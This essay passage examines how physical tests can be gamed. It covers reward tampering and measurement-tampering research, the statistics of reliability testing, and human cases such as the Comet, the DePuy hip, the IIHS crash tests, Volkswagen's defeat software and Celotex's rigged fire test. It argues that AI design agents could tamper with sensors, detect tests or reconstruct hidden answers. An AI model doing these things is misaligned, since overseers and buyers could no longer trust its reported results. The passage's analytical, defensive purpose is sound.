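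### The theory of reward tampering

In reinforcement learning, reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. If tampering raises the reward more than doing the task does, training favours tampering.

Suppose an agent can either improve the pump from 75.5% to 80% or alter the calculation so that it reports 100% for any pump. An agent that maximises the reported score will alter the calculation. Theorists including Orseau and Ring (2011) and Hibbard (2012) discussed an alternative, current utility optimisation, in which the agent rates each possible future by what it values now. Its current calculation still rates the pump with the altered score at 75.5%, so the agent prefers to build the 80% pump.

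That removes the reason to change the formula, but not necessarily the reason to interfere with the sensor. If the agent's current formula uses the meter's reading, disturbing the meter still raises the value it calculates. To avoid this, the agent has to care about the real flow of water and be able to estimate it without the meter.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) turned the idea into a working method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Whenever a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the agent predicts how it would behave with and without learning from it. The agent scores both predicted behaviors with its current estimate of reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score.

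The tests covered four simple grid worlds and three simulated machines. Two of the machines had a modelled sensor fault that added extra reward under certain conditions. In one, a four-legged robot earned extra reward when it hit the ground hard while moving fast, to imitate a motion sensor pushed past its limit. Ordinary learners exploited the faults. With the new method, the simulated machines did about as well as learners trained on the true reward.

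The method needs some early experience without exploitation so that the agent can learn what normal progress looks like. It also needed help with the sensor problem in one grid world, where the agent had to water tomatoes but could make them all look watered by stepping into a bucket. For scoring, the researchers gave the method a model of the garden in which the bucket caused no illusion. Designers of a physical test may not have such a model, especially for a machine whose workings nobody understands.

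### Detecting a false set of measurements

Adding more instruments may not solve the problem, because an agent could fool them all. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They define measurement tampering as interfering with several measurements to make an outcome look good when it isn't, and they built four text datasets for testing ways to detect it.

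The simplest example is a short computer program that represents a diamond in a vault. A robber and a protector each take actions, then three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. All three are normally positive if the diamond is still there. But they can also all be positive after the robber has taken it, if a hard rock remains in the vault and other actions have changed the vault's reported shine and contents.

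A detector gets two groups of examples. In the trusted group, the actions are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements are always right. The other group includes some false positives, which are not labeled. In the diamond data, 40% of this group are real positives and 10% are false ones, so anyone who trusted every fully positive result would be wrong a fifth of the time. The detector has to separate real positives from false ones by how each result was produced.

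The methods Roger and colleagues tried beat simple alternatives on most of the data but did worse than a detector trained on the true answers. People wrote the tampering into the data, so the benchmarks measure how well detectors work but not how likely an agent is to tamper. All the examples are text or code, and none involves a real instrument.

The rock and the altered reports correspond to different risks on a test bench. The rock has a real property that the sensor detects, just as the pump's water has a real swirl. A pump that fools the flow meter is unlikely to fool a weighing scale as well, because the two instruments respond to different physical effects. But an agent that could write to the file containing both readings could change them together so that they matched exactly.

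## Failures that are too slow or too rare for the test

Even an accurate flow meter records only what happens during the test. A bench might run a pump for an hour, but the buyer will run it for 8,000 hours a year. A change that helps in the first hour but does harm later therefore raises the score, and an agent searching for high scores can accumulate such changes without detecting the harm.

### Efficient now, worn later

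Narrowing the gap around the impeller is an easy way to make a new pump more efficient, but grit wears the gap wider and the efficiency falls, even if the pump never seizes. Suppose two pumps each lift 10 litres a second by 20 m (all figures here are invented). Pump C has a very narrow gap with soft metal rings around it. Its efficiency starts at 80% and falls by one percentage point every 1,000 hours. Pump D has a wider gap and harder rings, so its efficiency starts at 77% but falls by only a quarter of a point every 1,000 hours.

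| | Pump C | Pump D |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency when new | 80% | 77% |
| After 4,000 hours | 76% | 76% |
| After 16,000 hours (two years) | 64% | 73% |
| Electricity over two years | 43,800 kWh | 41,900 kWh |

Pump C has the higher efficiency for the first 4,000 hours, which is five and a half months of continuous running. After 100 hours it has lost only 0.1 of a point, which is too little to distinguish from noise on many test benches. Taking the pump apart and measuring the rings might reveal the wear much sooner, but only if someone thinks to check them.

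### How many trials without a failure

Every pump wears, but some failures strike only one machine in a hundred or a thousand. Suppose each trial of a design succeeds with the same probability R, its reliability, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all succeed is Rⁿ. To have confidence C that the reliability is at least R, a tester needs enough trials that a design no better than R would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − C:

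Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show 99.9% reliability at 90% confidence, a tester needs 2,302 trials without a failure, because ln(0.1) / ln(0.999) is 2,301.4. A plan that allows one failure needs about 3,900 trials.

| Reliability to show | Failure-free trials needed at 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22 |
| 99% | 230 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 |
| 99.99% | 23,025 |

An agent whose 20 prototypes all pass has therefore shown a reliability of only 89%. The one robot program that succeeded in all ten of Wang and colleagues' new scenes has shown a reliability of 79%.

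Revising a design makes this harder, because the new version may have a new weakness, so strictly the count starts again. Submitting many designs also lets some unreliable ones through by luck, as with any selection from noisy scores. Each trial also has to last as long as the machine is meant to. To show directly that 99.9% of pumps survive five years, a manufacturer would have to run 2,302 of them for five years.

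### One failure in a billion hours

For a machine that fails at a constant rate, testers can count hours instead of trials:

failure-free hours = −ln(1 − C) / failure rate

A common target for failures that would bring down an airliner is at most one per billion flight hours. Showing this with 90% confidence takes 2.3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 263 years with a thousand machines running day and night. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such reliability for software because they require far too much testing. It also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, don't solve the problem. The same test-time arithmetic applies to physical machines such as pumps.

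Tests of individual parts can show how rarely a system with a backup will fail, provided the parts fail independently. If a pump and its backup each fail on one mission in 1,000, independence means both will fail on one in a million. But two pumps that draw the same gritty water may well fail together, and testing the one-in-a-million figure directly would take 2.3 million missions. Butler and Finelli identify independent failure as the key assumption behind backup software too.

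Self-driving cars have a similar problem. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that these cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries to drive that far. The study concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety.

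Testing can still measure more ordinary levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The 230 trials that show 99% reliability are feasible for a factory that makes thousands of pumps, but not for an agent with 20 prototypes.

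### Speeding up ageing with heat

Engineers can shorten a life test by making the conditions harsher than normal use, then extrapolating back. For electronics, the harsher condition is often heat, and the extrapolation uses the Arrhenius formula:

acceleration factor = exp[(Eₐ / k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Eₐ is the activation energy, which describes how strongly heat speeds up the process that causes the failure. k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts (eV) per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin. The chip maker Analog Devices runs chips at 125 °C for 1,000 hours and converts the result to use at 55 °C with an activation energy of 0.7 eV, according to Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations*:

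exp[(0.7 / 0.0000862) × (1/328 − 1/398)] ≈ 78

Six weeks in the oven therefore stand for about 78,000 hours, or almost nine years. That figure depends heavily on the activation energy. Suppose 100 chips survive the 1,000 hours without a failure. The failure-free formula then gives an upper limit, at 90% confidence, on the share of chips that will fail within ten years at 55 °C:

| Activation energy | What 1,000 hours at 125 °C stand for | Upper limit on failures in ten years |
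|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 9 months | 27% |
| 0.5 eV | 2.6 years | 9% |
| 0.7 eV | 8.9 years | 3% |
| 1.0 eV | 57 years | 0.4% |

In every row, 100 chips went into the oven and all 100 came out working. To find the activation energy, engineers have to run chips at several temperatures until enough of them fail.

The method also assumes that heat speeds up the failure that matters and causes no others. The test laboratory Delserro Engineering Solutions points out that a test at constant temperature does not reveal failures caused by repeated heating and cooling. A plastic seal that softens at 110 °C, on the other hand, would fail in the oven but might last for decades at 55 °C.

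An agent that optimizes its designs for the oven test can make the first of these errors worse. Suppose a circuit board in normal use fails from heat once per million hours and from vibration once per million hours. At 125 °C the heat failures become 78 times as frequent and the vibration failures stay the same, so the test produces 79 failures per million hours. Another board has half as many heat failures but five times as many vibration failures, so the test produces only 44. The agent would choose the second board because it has fewer of the failures that the test speeds up, although in normal use it fails almost three times as often.

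### The Comet's test cabin

Human engineers at the British company de Havilland designed the Comet, the first jet airliner in scheduled passenger service, in the late 1940s. It cruised above 35,000 feet, and the pressure difference between its cabin and the outside air was about 50% greater than in other airliners. This pressure stretched the cabin once per flight, and repeated stretching causes fatigue, in which cracks form and slowly grow.

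According to *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), the report of the official inquiry, de Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure. British rules required the cabin to withstand one and a third times the working pressure without permanent deformation. Both the company and the regulator believed that a cabin that survived the higher pressure undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

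In 1953, when Comets were already carrying passengers, de Havilland tested fatigue directly. It repeatedly loaded the front section of cabin from the earlier pressure tests to working pressure. The skin failed at the corner of a window after about 18,000 cycles. The company wanted a life of 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

In January 1954 a Comet airliner broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights. In April another broke up near Naples after 900. All 56 people on board the two aircraft died. Investigators then put a complete Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised and depressurised its cabin to imitate flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 real flights, and its cabin failed after 1,830 more simulated ones, starting at the corner of a window.

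According to the inquiry, the earlier pressure tests probably explain part of the difference. At working pressure, the stress at the window corners was over 40,000 pounds per square inch. Doubling the pressure should have taken it past the roughly 65,000 at which the aluminium breaks, yet the test section had survived. The metal at the corners had stretched permanently while the skin around it stayed elastic, which lowered the stress at the corners each time the cabin was pressurised again. Passenger aircraft had never been taken to double pressure, so their corners took the full stress on every flight.

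The inquiry called this a partial explanation and said it could not be proved directly. The test section was also incomplete, and a stiff bulkhead near its windows may have changed the stresses there. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the earlier overload might lengthen the section's life, but thought that 18,000 cycles left a large safety margin. The inquiry found this reasonable given what engineers knew at the time.

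A safety margin would not have corrected the mistake. The inquiry expected the fatigue lives of nominally identical, highly stressed structures to vary by a factor of at least nine. If the test section were the strongest cabin in that range, the weakest would last 18,000 / 9 = 2,000 flights, and both aircraft broke up well before that. Dividing the life of the aircraft tested in the tank by nine gives 340 flights, a limit that would have grounded the fleet in time.

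The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* reports that British rules later required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests. An agent with only a few prototypes would have the same reason as de Havilland to use one specimen for both tests.

### A hip joint that passed its wear tests

The ASR was an artificial hip joint from the company DePuy, with a metal head that turned in a metal cup. Manufacturers test such joints in a hip simulator, a physical machine that moves real implants through a walking motion in a liquid. Researchers measure how much metal wears away. The simulator saves time by running continuously. Medley (2016), in *Can physical joint simulators be used to anticipate clinical wear problems*, treats 2 million cycles as a year in a patient, and a simulator running at one cycle a second completes them in 23 days.

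Early tests of metal joints mostly used a standard walking motion and correctly positioned parts. *Simulation and measurement of wear in metal-on-metal bearings in vitro* (Fisher, Al Hajjar and colleagues, 2012) reports wear below 1 cubic millimetre per million cycles under those conditions. But surgeons cannot position every joint perfectly. When the group tilted the shallow cup of one 39 mm joint too steeply, wear rose more than 20-fold. Shifting the cup by half a millimetre, too little to show up on an X-ray, raised wear more than 50-fold because the head ran against the cup's rim.

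*Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011) reports that DePuy's ASR artificial hip met the European standards for simulator tests, and that the rules did not require a trial in patients. The ASR went on sale in Europe in 2003. Some patients developed problems about two years after their operations, once metal debris had damaged the tissue around the joint. By 2007 the Australian joint registry was reporting that surgeons had replaced or repaired 5.16% of ASR joints within two years, compared with an expected rate of about 1% a year. DePuy sold more than 93,000 before it recalled the ASR in August 2010. *Accelerating failure rate of the ASR total hip replacement* (Langton et al., 2011) estimated that, at one centre, 25% of the ASR joints that resurface the bone and 48.8% of the ASR total hip replacements failed within six years.

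Laboratory tests could have predicted this failure. Medley found that simulator data published before the ASR's release indicated some risk of high wear. Much of the testing behind the ASR used similar joints instead of the ASR itself. The ASR's cup also had unusually thin walls. Researchers studied how the cup deformed, but Medley found no published wear tests of deformed cups.

Even a later test of the ASR itself left the important question open. In *A Comparison of the Wear of Two Different Surface Replacement Metal-on-Metal Bearings*, Al-Hajjar, Clarkson and colleagues (2014) tested it against its main rival, the Birmingham hip. Two of the researchers were paid consultants to DePuy. The ASR had a much tighter fit, with a clearance of 115 micrometres against the Birmingham's 288, but the two wore at similar rates when the machine pushed the head against the rim. The test used only five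 ASR joints and four Birmingham joints, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The machine also pushed both heads sideways by the same distance on every step. The ASR's cup was shallower, so in patients its head might reach the rim more often or press on it harder, but Al-Hajjar and colleagues say their test could not measure this. O'Dwyer Lancaster-Jones, Williams and colleagues could later design a simulator test for ceramic joints that varies the cup's position and measures whether the head moves out of place, because engineers had learned what to look for.

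A trial in patients did find a problem with the ASR. The American regulator asked for the trial before it would approve the resurfacing version, and Cohen reports that 4.9% of patients who received that version had fractures within two years. DePuy withdrew its application.

### Models, margins and inspection

Engineers can reply that they have never relied on tests alone for slow failures. Most pumps and bridges last for decades, though nobody tested their designs for that long, because engineers understand how they wear out. Engineers calculate the damage each load does, leave a margin for what they cannot calculate, and inspect for damage during use.

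The Comet inquiry recommended this kind of mixture. It considered testing large numbers of cabins impractical, so it wanted designers to calculate the stress throughout the structure and check the results with strain gauges, which measure how much the metal stretches. It thought two complete cabins would probably be enough, one to test strength and one to test fatigue. De Havilland also planned to lower the stress in the cabin, in general and where it was highest.

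Aircraft designers also changed what they expected of a structure. The Comet had a safe-life design, in which each critical part gets a fixed number of flights before repair or replacement. The FAA contrasts this with the fail-safe design of the Boeing 707, in which other parts can carry the load if one breaks. Modern rules combine the two approaches in damage tolerance, which requires the aircraft to stay safe with a certain amount of damage until the next inspection.

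Inspection can reduce the risk of failure to a level that would take thousands of trials to demonstrate. Suppose a crack takes a little over 3,000 flights to grow from a visible size to a dangerous one, and mechanics inspect the part every 1,000 flights, so they have three chances to find it. If they find 90% of such cracks at each inspection, they will miss one in 1,000 all three times, provided the misses are independent. The misses may not be independent, since a crack behind a panel could go unseen at every inspection. The calculation also assumes that the mechanics know which part to inspect.

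### When nobody knows how a design will fail

All these methods depend on knowing how the machine is likely to fail. A model of fatigue doesn't predict corrosion, and a margin based on ordinary pumps may be too small for a new kind of pump. An agent that puts catalogue bearings in a conventional housing can rely on what engineers already know about both. If it invents a new shape or combines materials that nobody has used together, much of that knowledge no longer applies, even if every prototype passes its tests.

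An unfamiliar design can still be reliable. Medley describes hip cups with a liner of a new, highly cross-linked plastic. When surgeons removed the first liners from patients, the surfaces looked very different from those in the simulator, apparently because hard particles had got into the joint. The tests had missed this, but the liners still wore slowly and have apparently performed well for up to 20 years. The designers were partly lucky that the particles did little harm.

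Medley advises giving every new feature that could affect wear its own test, under the conditions most likely to cause trouble. He doubts that standard tests can do this, since the right test depends on the feature. If the risk still looks too high, he suggests going back to a design with fewer changes from existing products. A company that introduces one new joint every few years can follow this advice, but an agent can propose hundreds of new features in the two years it took for the ASR's problems to appear. There seems to be no published study of how long agent-designed machines last in use.

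Engineers can learn more from a few prototypes if they keep testing after the prototypes have passed. If twenty pumps all run for 1,000 hours without failing, the test shows a reliability of 89% over that time, but not which part would have failed first. Running some of the pumps until they break reveals that part, and the engineers can design the next test around it. Engineers found the weak point at the Comet's windows this way, by testing one aircraft in a water tank until it failed after 1,830 simulated flights.

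## What happened when companies designed products to pass physical tests

De Havilland's engineers wanted an accurate answer when they tested whether the Comet was safe. Companies also run tests to get a certificate they need before they can sell a product, or a rating that helps it sell. They have designed cars, appliances and building materials for such tests for decades, which gives the longest record of what happens when designers optimise for physical measurements. The designers were all human. The best-documented cases ended in scandal or dispute, so they show how a product can pass without doing what the test was meant to ensure, but not how often this happens.

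### Cars strengthened on one side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes ratings. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only the outer quarter of its front. This imitates hitting a tree or pole with one corner, so the impact misses the car's main front structure. The IIHS measures how far the crash pushes metal into the cabin and the forces on a dummy. It tested only the driver's side, because cars always carry a driver but often have no passenger.

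Carmakers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good". The IIHS next crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports that only one performed well enough for a good rating there, while three were acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. In the RAV4, metal came up to 13 inches further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and the door opened. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front*, Toyota had reinforced the driver's side in later model years but not the passenger's side.

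Some of the difference had innocent causes. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, and for two of the seven cars the gap was small enough to be normal variation between crashes. But four cars had substantially more intrusion on the passenger's side. Two of these looked symmetrical even after engineers removed the bumper covers, so only another crash could reveal the difference. The reinforcement was probably a stronger material or a few extra millimetres of metal.

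The RAV4 was weak on the passenger's side only in the type of crash that nobody tested on that side. When the IIHS ran an older test, the moderate overlap test, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and one other SUV, both performed well. In this test, 40% of the car's front hits the barrier. Countries that drive on the left also run it, with the driver on the right, so a carmaker that sells worldwide has to protect both sides.

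Nobody deceived anyone in this case. The IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more cars sooner. The test made drivers much safer and presumably left passengers no worse off than before, even though it covered only the driver's side. In 2017 the IIHS added a passenger-side version with dummies in both front seats, as Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher* describes.

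### Volkswagen's test mode

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which harm people's health. American regulators measure these emissions while a car drives in place on a set of rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, and follows a published sequence of speeds. The NOx limit for the cars in this case was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University measured NOx emissions from diesel cars on real roads instead. Their sponsor, the International Council on Clean Transportation, wanted to show European lawmakers that low NOx emissions were feasible, according to the university's emissions centre (CAFEE, 2019). They were not looking for cheating. The project's award was about $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on five routes in California. They also tested two of the cars on rollers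 at a state laboratory. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) report the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*.

| | Laboratory result | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 0.022 g/km, half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Car B | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Car C | not tested | within the limit, except about 10 times over it on a hilly route |

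Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. The road tests began with a warm engine, which should have made them easier to pass than the laboratory test, which began with a cold one. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that both high emitters were Volkswagens.

In a plea agreement with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that engineers working on a new diesel in 2006 had realised they could not meet the stricter American emissions limit with a car that enough people would buy. They wrote software that recognised the published driving sequence used in the test, ran the emission controls fully during it, and cut them back on the road. Some engineers objected that autumn, but a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

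Cutting back the emissions controls had advantages for buyers. Volkswagen's larger engines used less of the liquid that removes NOx from the exhaust, which allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services. Running the controls fully could also wear out the car. When parts began to fail in customers' smaller-engined cars around 2012, engineers suspected that the software was staying in test mode on the road and straining the exhaust system. They changed it so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. They made detection more reliable by having the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen later installed the updated software in cars already on the road and told customers that it was an improvement.

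The laboratory instruments worked properly, and the cars were clean when tested on the rollers. The claim about measurement was therefore correct, but the claim about goals was badly wrong.

The road measurements showed a discrepancy but did not explain it. Car C also exceeded the limit on hills, and an engine can emit more outside the tested conditions even if no software recognises the test. When California's regulators asked about the results, Volkswagen employees used that uncertainty to blame driving patterns and technical problems, and offered supposed fixes. The regulators ran more tests, asked more detailed questions and threatened not to certify the company's 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told them that some cars treated their exhaust differently on the rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted using the software on 3 September, more than two years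 after the road tests.

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a public notice of violation. The software was in about 590,000 cars in the United States, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, and the smaller engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx. A week later the EPA said it would start screening cars for such software. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, on top of earlier settlements worth billions.

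### Extra boards in a fire test

In June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. In its 2024 final report, the Grenfell Tower Inquiry concentrated on the Reynobond cladding panels in the tower's outer wall and Celotex's RS5000 insulation behind them.

British fire tests for complete walls use a rig several metres high. Testers build the wall on it, light a fire at the bottom and record how hot the wall gets further up. The insulation maker Celotex wanted a pass to compete with Kingspan, which dominated the market for insulation on tall buildings. Its wall failed the first test. Inside Housing's *Systematic dishonesty by product manufacturers very significant reason for Grenfell's deadly cladding* reports that Celotex reinforced the rig with fire-resisting boards for the second test, which the wall passed in May 2014. Neither the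 official test report nor the company's marketing mentioned the boards, and the Grenfell inquiry called this "rigging" the test.

The sensors again recorded real temperatures, but on a wall that differed from the one Celotex advertised. The test took place at an outside laboratory, the Building Research Establishment, but independent instruments did not protect against a false description of the specimen. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 25* describes long questioning about whether Mr Clark, who wrote the laboratory's test report, knew about the boards. A Celotex witness claimed that Clark had suggested thicker cladding panels after the first failure, but Clark could not recall the conversation.

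A good test result for one version of the Reynobond panels was also poor evidence about the version buyers received. The maker, Arconic, sold the panels either flat, for riveting to the wall, or folded into hanging trays called cassettes. The cassettes, which were used on Grenfell Tower, performed much worse in fire tests, and the inquiry found that Arconic had concealed how dangerous they were.

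These fire tests give no single figure for the gap comparable to Volkswagen's factor of 40. The boards became known only after the Grenfell fire. In a statement carried in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, Celotex says that after the fire it reviewed how it had tested and marketed RS5000 and disclosed the results to the inquiry. In 2018 the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new high-rise homes in England, which largely replaced testing how those walls perform with a rule about what they are made of.

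### An efficiency rating for mild weather

The dispute about portable air conditioners is less serious, but it shows how much can depend on the way people average accurate measurements. These machines get rid of a room's heat through a window. A two-hose model draws in outdoor air, heats it and blows it out again. A one-hose model blows out air from the room, and warm outdoor air leaks into the house to replace it, which is called infiltration. People notice the machine's cold air but are less likely to blame the machine for warm air coming in elsewhere.

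Paul Christiano, who took part in the dispute, gave a simple formula for the loss:

share of cooling lost = (outdoor temperature − room temperature) / (exhaust temperature − room temperature)

The top of the fraction is proportional to the heat each unit of incoming air brings in, and the bottom is proportional to the heat each unit of exhaust carries out. On a mild day, the incoming air is barely warmer than the room, so little cooling is lost.

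The American rating method, which the Department of Energy (2016) established, does take infiltration into account. It measures cooling at two outdoor temperatures, 95°F and 83°F (35°C and 28°C), with the room at 80°F. *Preregistration*, a 2022 post by John Wentworth, points out that the milder condition, only 3°F warmer than the room, gets 80% of the weight. Suppose the exhaust is 30°F hotter than the room, roughly what Wentworth later measured:

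| Outdoor temperature | Cooling lost | Weight in the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 83°F | 3 / 30 = 10% | 80% |
| 95°F | 15 / 30 = 50% | 20% |
| Weighted average | 18% | |

A buyer who relied on the average would expect to lose less than a fifth of the cooling but would lose half of it on a 95°F day.

The weighting is defensible because American law requires the test to represent average use, and people run air conditioners on many days milder than 95°F. But an average over hours of use counts every hour equally, while people probably value cooling most in the hottest hours.

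Manufacturers had some influence on the method, none of it secret or illegal. Comments from the rulemaking, linked in *Preregistration*, suggest they feared that single-hose machines might not survive in the market if ratings fully counted infiltration. The Department of Energy published its first proposal in February 2015. Its revised proposal that November, *Energy Conservation Program* (2015), added a second cooling condition and recalculated infiltration to match. The change may have been a concession to manufacturers, a fairer picture of normal weather, or both. The industry's trade association also writes its own test standard, which the Department helped to revise and then adopted, with changes, for a future version of the official test.

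The rating can still mislead buyers. Two energy organisations from the American Northwest complained that portable air conditioners may look more efficient than room ones, although the opposite is generally true. The Department of Energy replied in *Energy Conservation Program* (2023) that people use the two differently. In one survey, 47% of people with room air conditioners used them as their main cooling, compared with 22% of people with portable ones.

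The same document introduced a new method that the Department of Energy considers more representative, but manufacturers don't have to use it until new efficiency standards based on it take effect. The current standards, which became binding in January 2025, use the older method, according to the Department. In May 2025 the Department proposed to stop regulating portable air conditioners. If it does, the standards and the test will no longer apply, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOE Announces New Wave of Energy Efficiency Rollbacks*. The older method was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026.

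### Wentworth's bedroom

Wentworth had used single-hose air conditioners as an example of a bad product that survives because buyers don't notice its flaws. When commenters disagreed, he decided to test his own. He planned to build a second hose out of cardboard, run the air conditioner with and without it, and compare how much cooler the bedroom was than the air outside. He predicted that this temperature difference would be at least 50% greater with two hoses, and probably about double. Christiano expected it to be 33 to 43% greater.

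Both were wrong. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth reports that the second hose increased the difference by only 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high. But the room was still 13.1°F cooler than outdoors with the machine off, so the machine had not caused most of the difference he measured. He then compared the room's temperature in each high-fan test with its temperature when the machine was off, which he had not planned to do. By that measure, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F.

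The factor of two depends on how the cooling is calculated. Wentworth compared room temperatures, but it had become cooler outside by the time he ran the test with the machine off. Subtracting that test's indoor-outdoor difference of 13.1°F from the difference in each other test gives 5.6°F of cooling for one hose and 9.1°F for two with the fan on high, an improvement of about 63%. With the fan on low, the improvement is 28%. Wentworth's method is better if the neighbouring rooms kept the bedroom cool, which he thought likely, and the other is better if the bedroom's temperature followed the weather outside. The second hose clearly helped, but tests from one afternoon in one room can't establish by how much.

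Critics in the comments thought the difference mattered little to buyers. One, an engineer, pointed out that a one-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, colder than most people want. Shops also sell two-hose machines to anyone who wants one. The engineer also argued that adding a second hose costs a manufacturer more than the price of the hose, since it could require a bigger box or a redesign. Another commenter noted that people may care much more about the room they are in than about the rooms the warm air leaks into. Wentworth replied that a hose costs at most $20, on a machine that costs $300 to $500, and would be worth it for an improvement of much less than 100%.

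The critics are right that a one-hose air conditioner can be good enough, and that its low price may be a sensible reason to choose it. The comfortable bedroom is weak evidence, though, because the room was only about 69°F with the machine off. The sale of two-hose machines also doesn't show that buyers understand how the two types differ. A well-designed rating could help them, but the official one gives most weight to the weather in which the difference is smallest. An independent test by the review site Wirecutter also found little difference, but it measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine and could easily have missed warm air leaking in farther away.

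The thermometer readings did not settle this dispute, although nobody questioned them. Wentworth concluded that a measure chosen in advance usually fails to capture what people intended, especially at the first attempt. That supports his general view of testing, but he reached it after one of his confident predictions had failed, and he admitted that he might be avoiding evidence against that view.

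### Four ways to pass

In these cases, products or their makers got a good result in four ways. These ways differ in what they require of the designer and in which further measurements can expose them.

| Way of passing | Case | What it requires | Measurement that can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing to the test, without deceit | Small overlap crashes | Knowing the test conditions | The same test under conditions left out |
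| Detecting the test | Volkswagen | A signal that differs between test and use | The same measurement in ordinary use |
| Altering the specimen or rig | Celotex | Access to the specimen before the test | A test of a specimen that someone else buys or builds |
| Influencing the rules | Air conditioners | A say in how regulators write the test | A test under the conditions buyers care about |

Air conditioners are the weakest example in the table, because there is no evidence that anyone redesigned one to exploit the weighting. The rule favoured a product already on sale.

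This record gives some support to the view that physical tests ground design goals. Further physical measurements exposed the weak passenger sides and the Volkswagen software, and at least showed that a second hose helps. These measurements were possible because a company loses control of a machine once it sells it. Anyone can buy or borrow a car and measure the NOx in its exhaust, even if the company keeps its software secret. A project with an award of less than $70,000 started an investigation that cost Volkswagen billions.

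However, somebody first had to think of the new measurement and pay for it. The IIHS test was four years old when the Institute published its comparison of the two sides, and Volkswagen sold cars with the software from 2009 to 2015. In the case where people died, nobody made the extra measurement in time.

### What carries over to AI agents

Volkswagen and Celotex wanted sales, and some of their employees knew that they were deceiving people. The crash-test case carries over most directly to design agents because it didn't require bad intent. The score counted only one side of the car, which gave manufacturers a reason to put all the reinforcement there, and an agent scored in the same way would have the same reason.

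Even software like Volkswagen's could arise without anyone planning to cheat or telling the agent about a test. If an agent tunes an engine's controller and is scored on both low NOx on the test rollers and low running costs on the road, it may find that it scores best with strong emission controls when the steering wheel is still and weak ones when it moves. Removing the controller's access to the steering angle might not be enough, because it could still detect the test from the driving sequence.

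Companies could design for these tests because regulators publish them. Manufacturers need to know what the law requires, and different laboratories need to get the same result. A language-model agent can read the same documents, and may have learned them in training. Keeping some test conditions secret would help with agents, as it would with companies, but those conditions would need protection, since some agents in OWE-Bench tried to reconstruct hidden answers.

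Celotex needed only two tests to pass because its staff could work out what to change. Since the rules are public, an agent can simulate the official test thousands of times before building anything, then build only the design that performs best. A high price for each physical test therefore limits an agent's search less than it seems to, at least where the simulator is good.

Agents have less opportunity than companies to game a test in other ways. An agent that submits a drawing to an independent workshop can't hide extra boards in the specimen, although an agent that runs the workshop might. Agents also don't lobby regulators, but an agent that writes its own test plan, as the Georgia agent did, has more influence over the rules than any air-conditioner manufacturer had.

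**Legal liability.** Companies cheated despite the threat of heavy penalties, though the threat may have deterred others. Individuals can also be punished. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who helped design the software, pleaded guilty to his part in the conspiracy, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty for His Role in Conspiracy*. A court can't fine or imprison an agent, so any deterrent has to work through the people who build it, use it or sell its designs. In a comment on his test plan, Wentworth suggested making AI companies liable for the harm their systems cause, to encourage them to fix faults before release. He expected this to help if people generally notice problems, but mostly to fail otherwise, because people don't sue over harm they haven't noticed.

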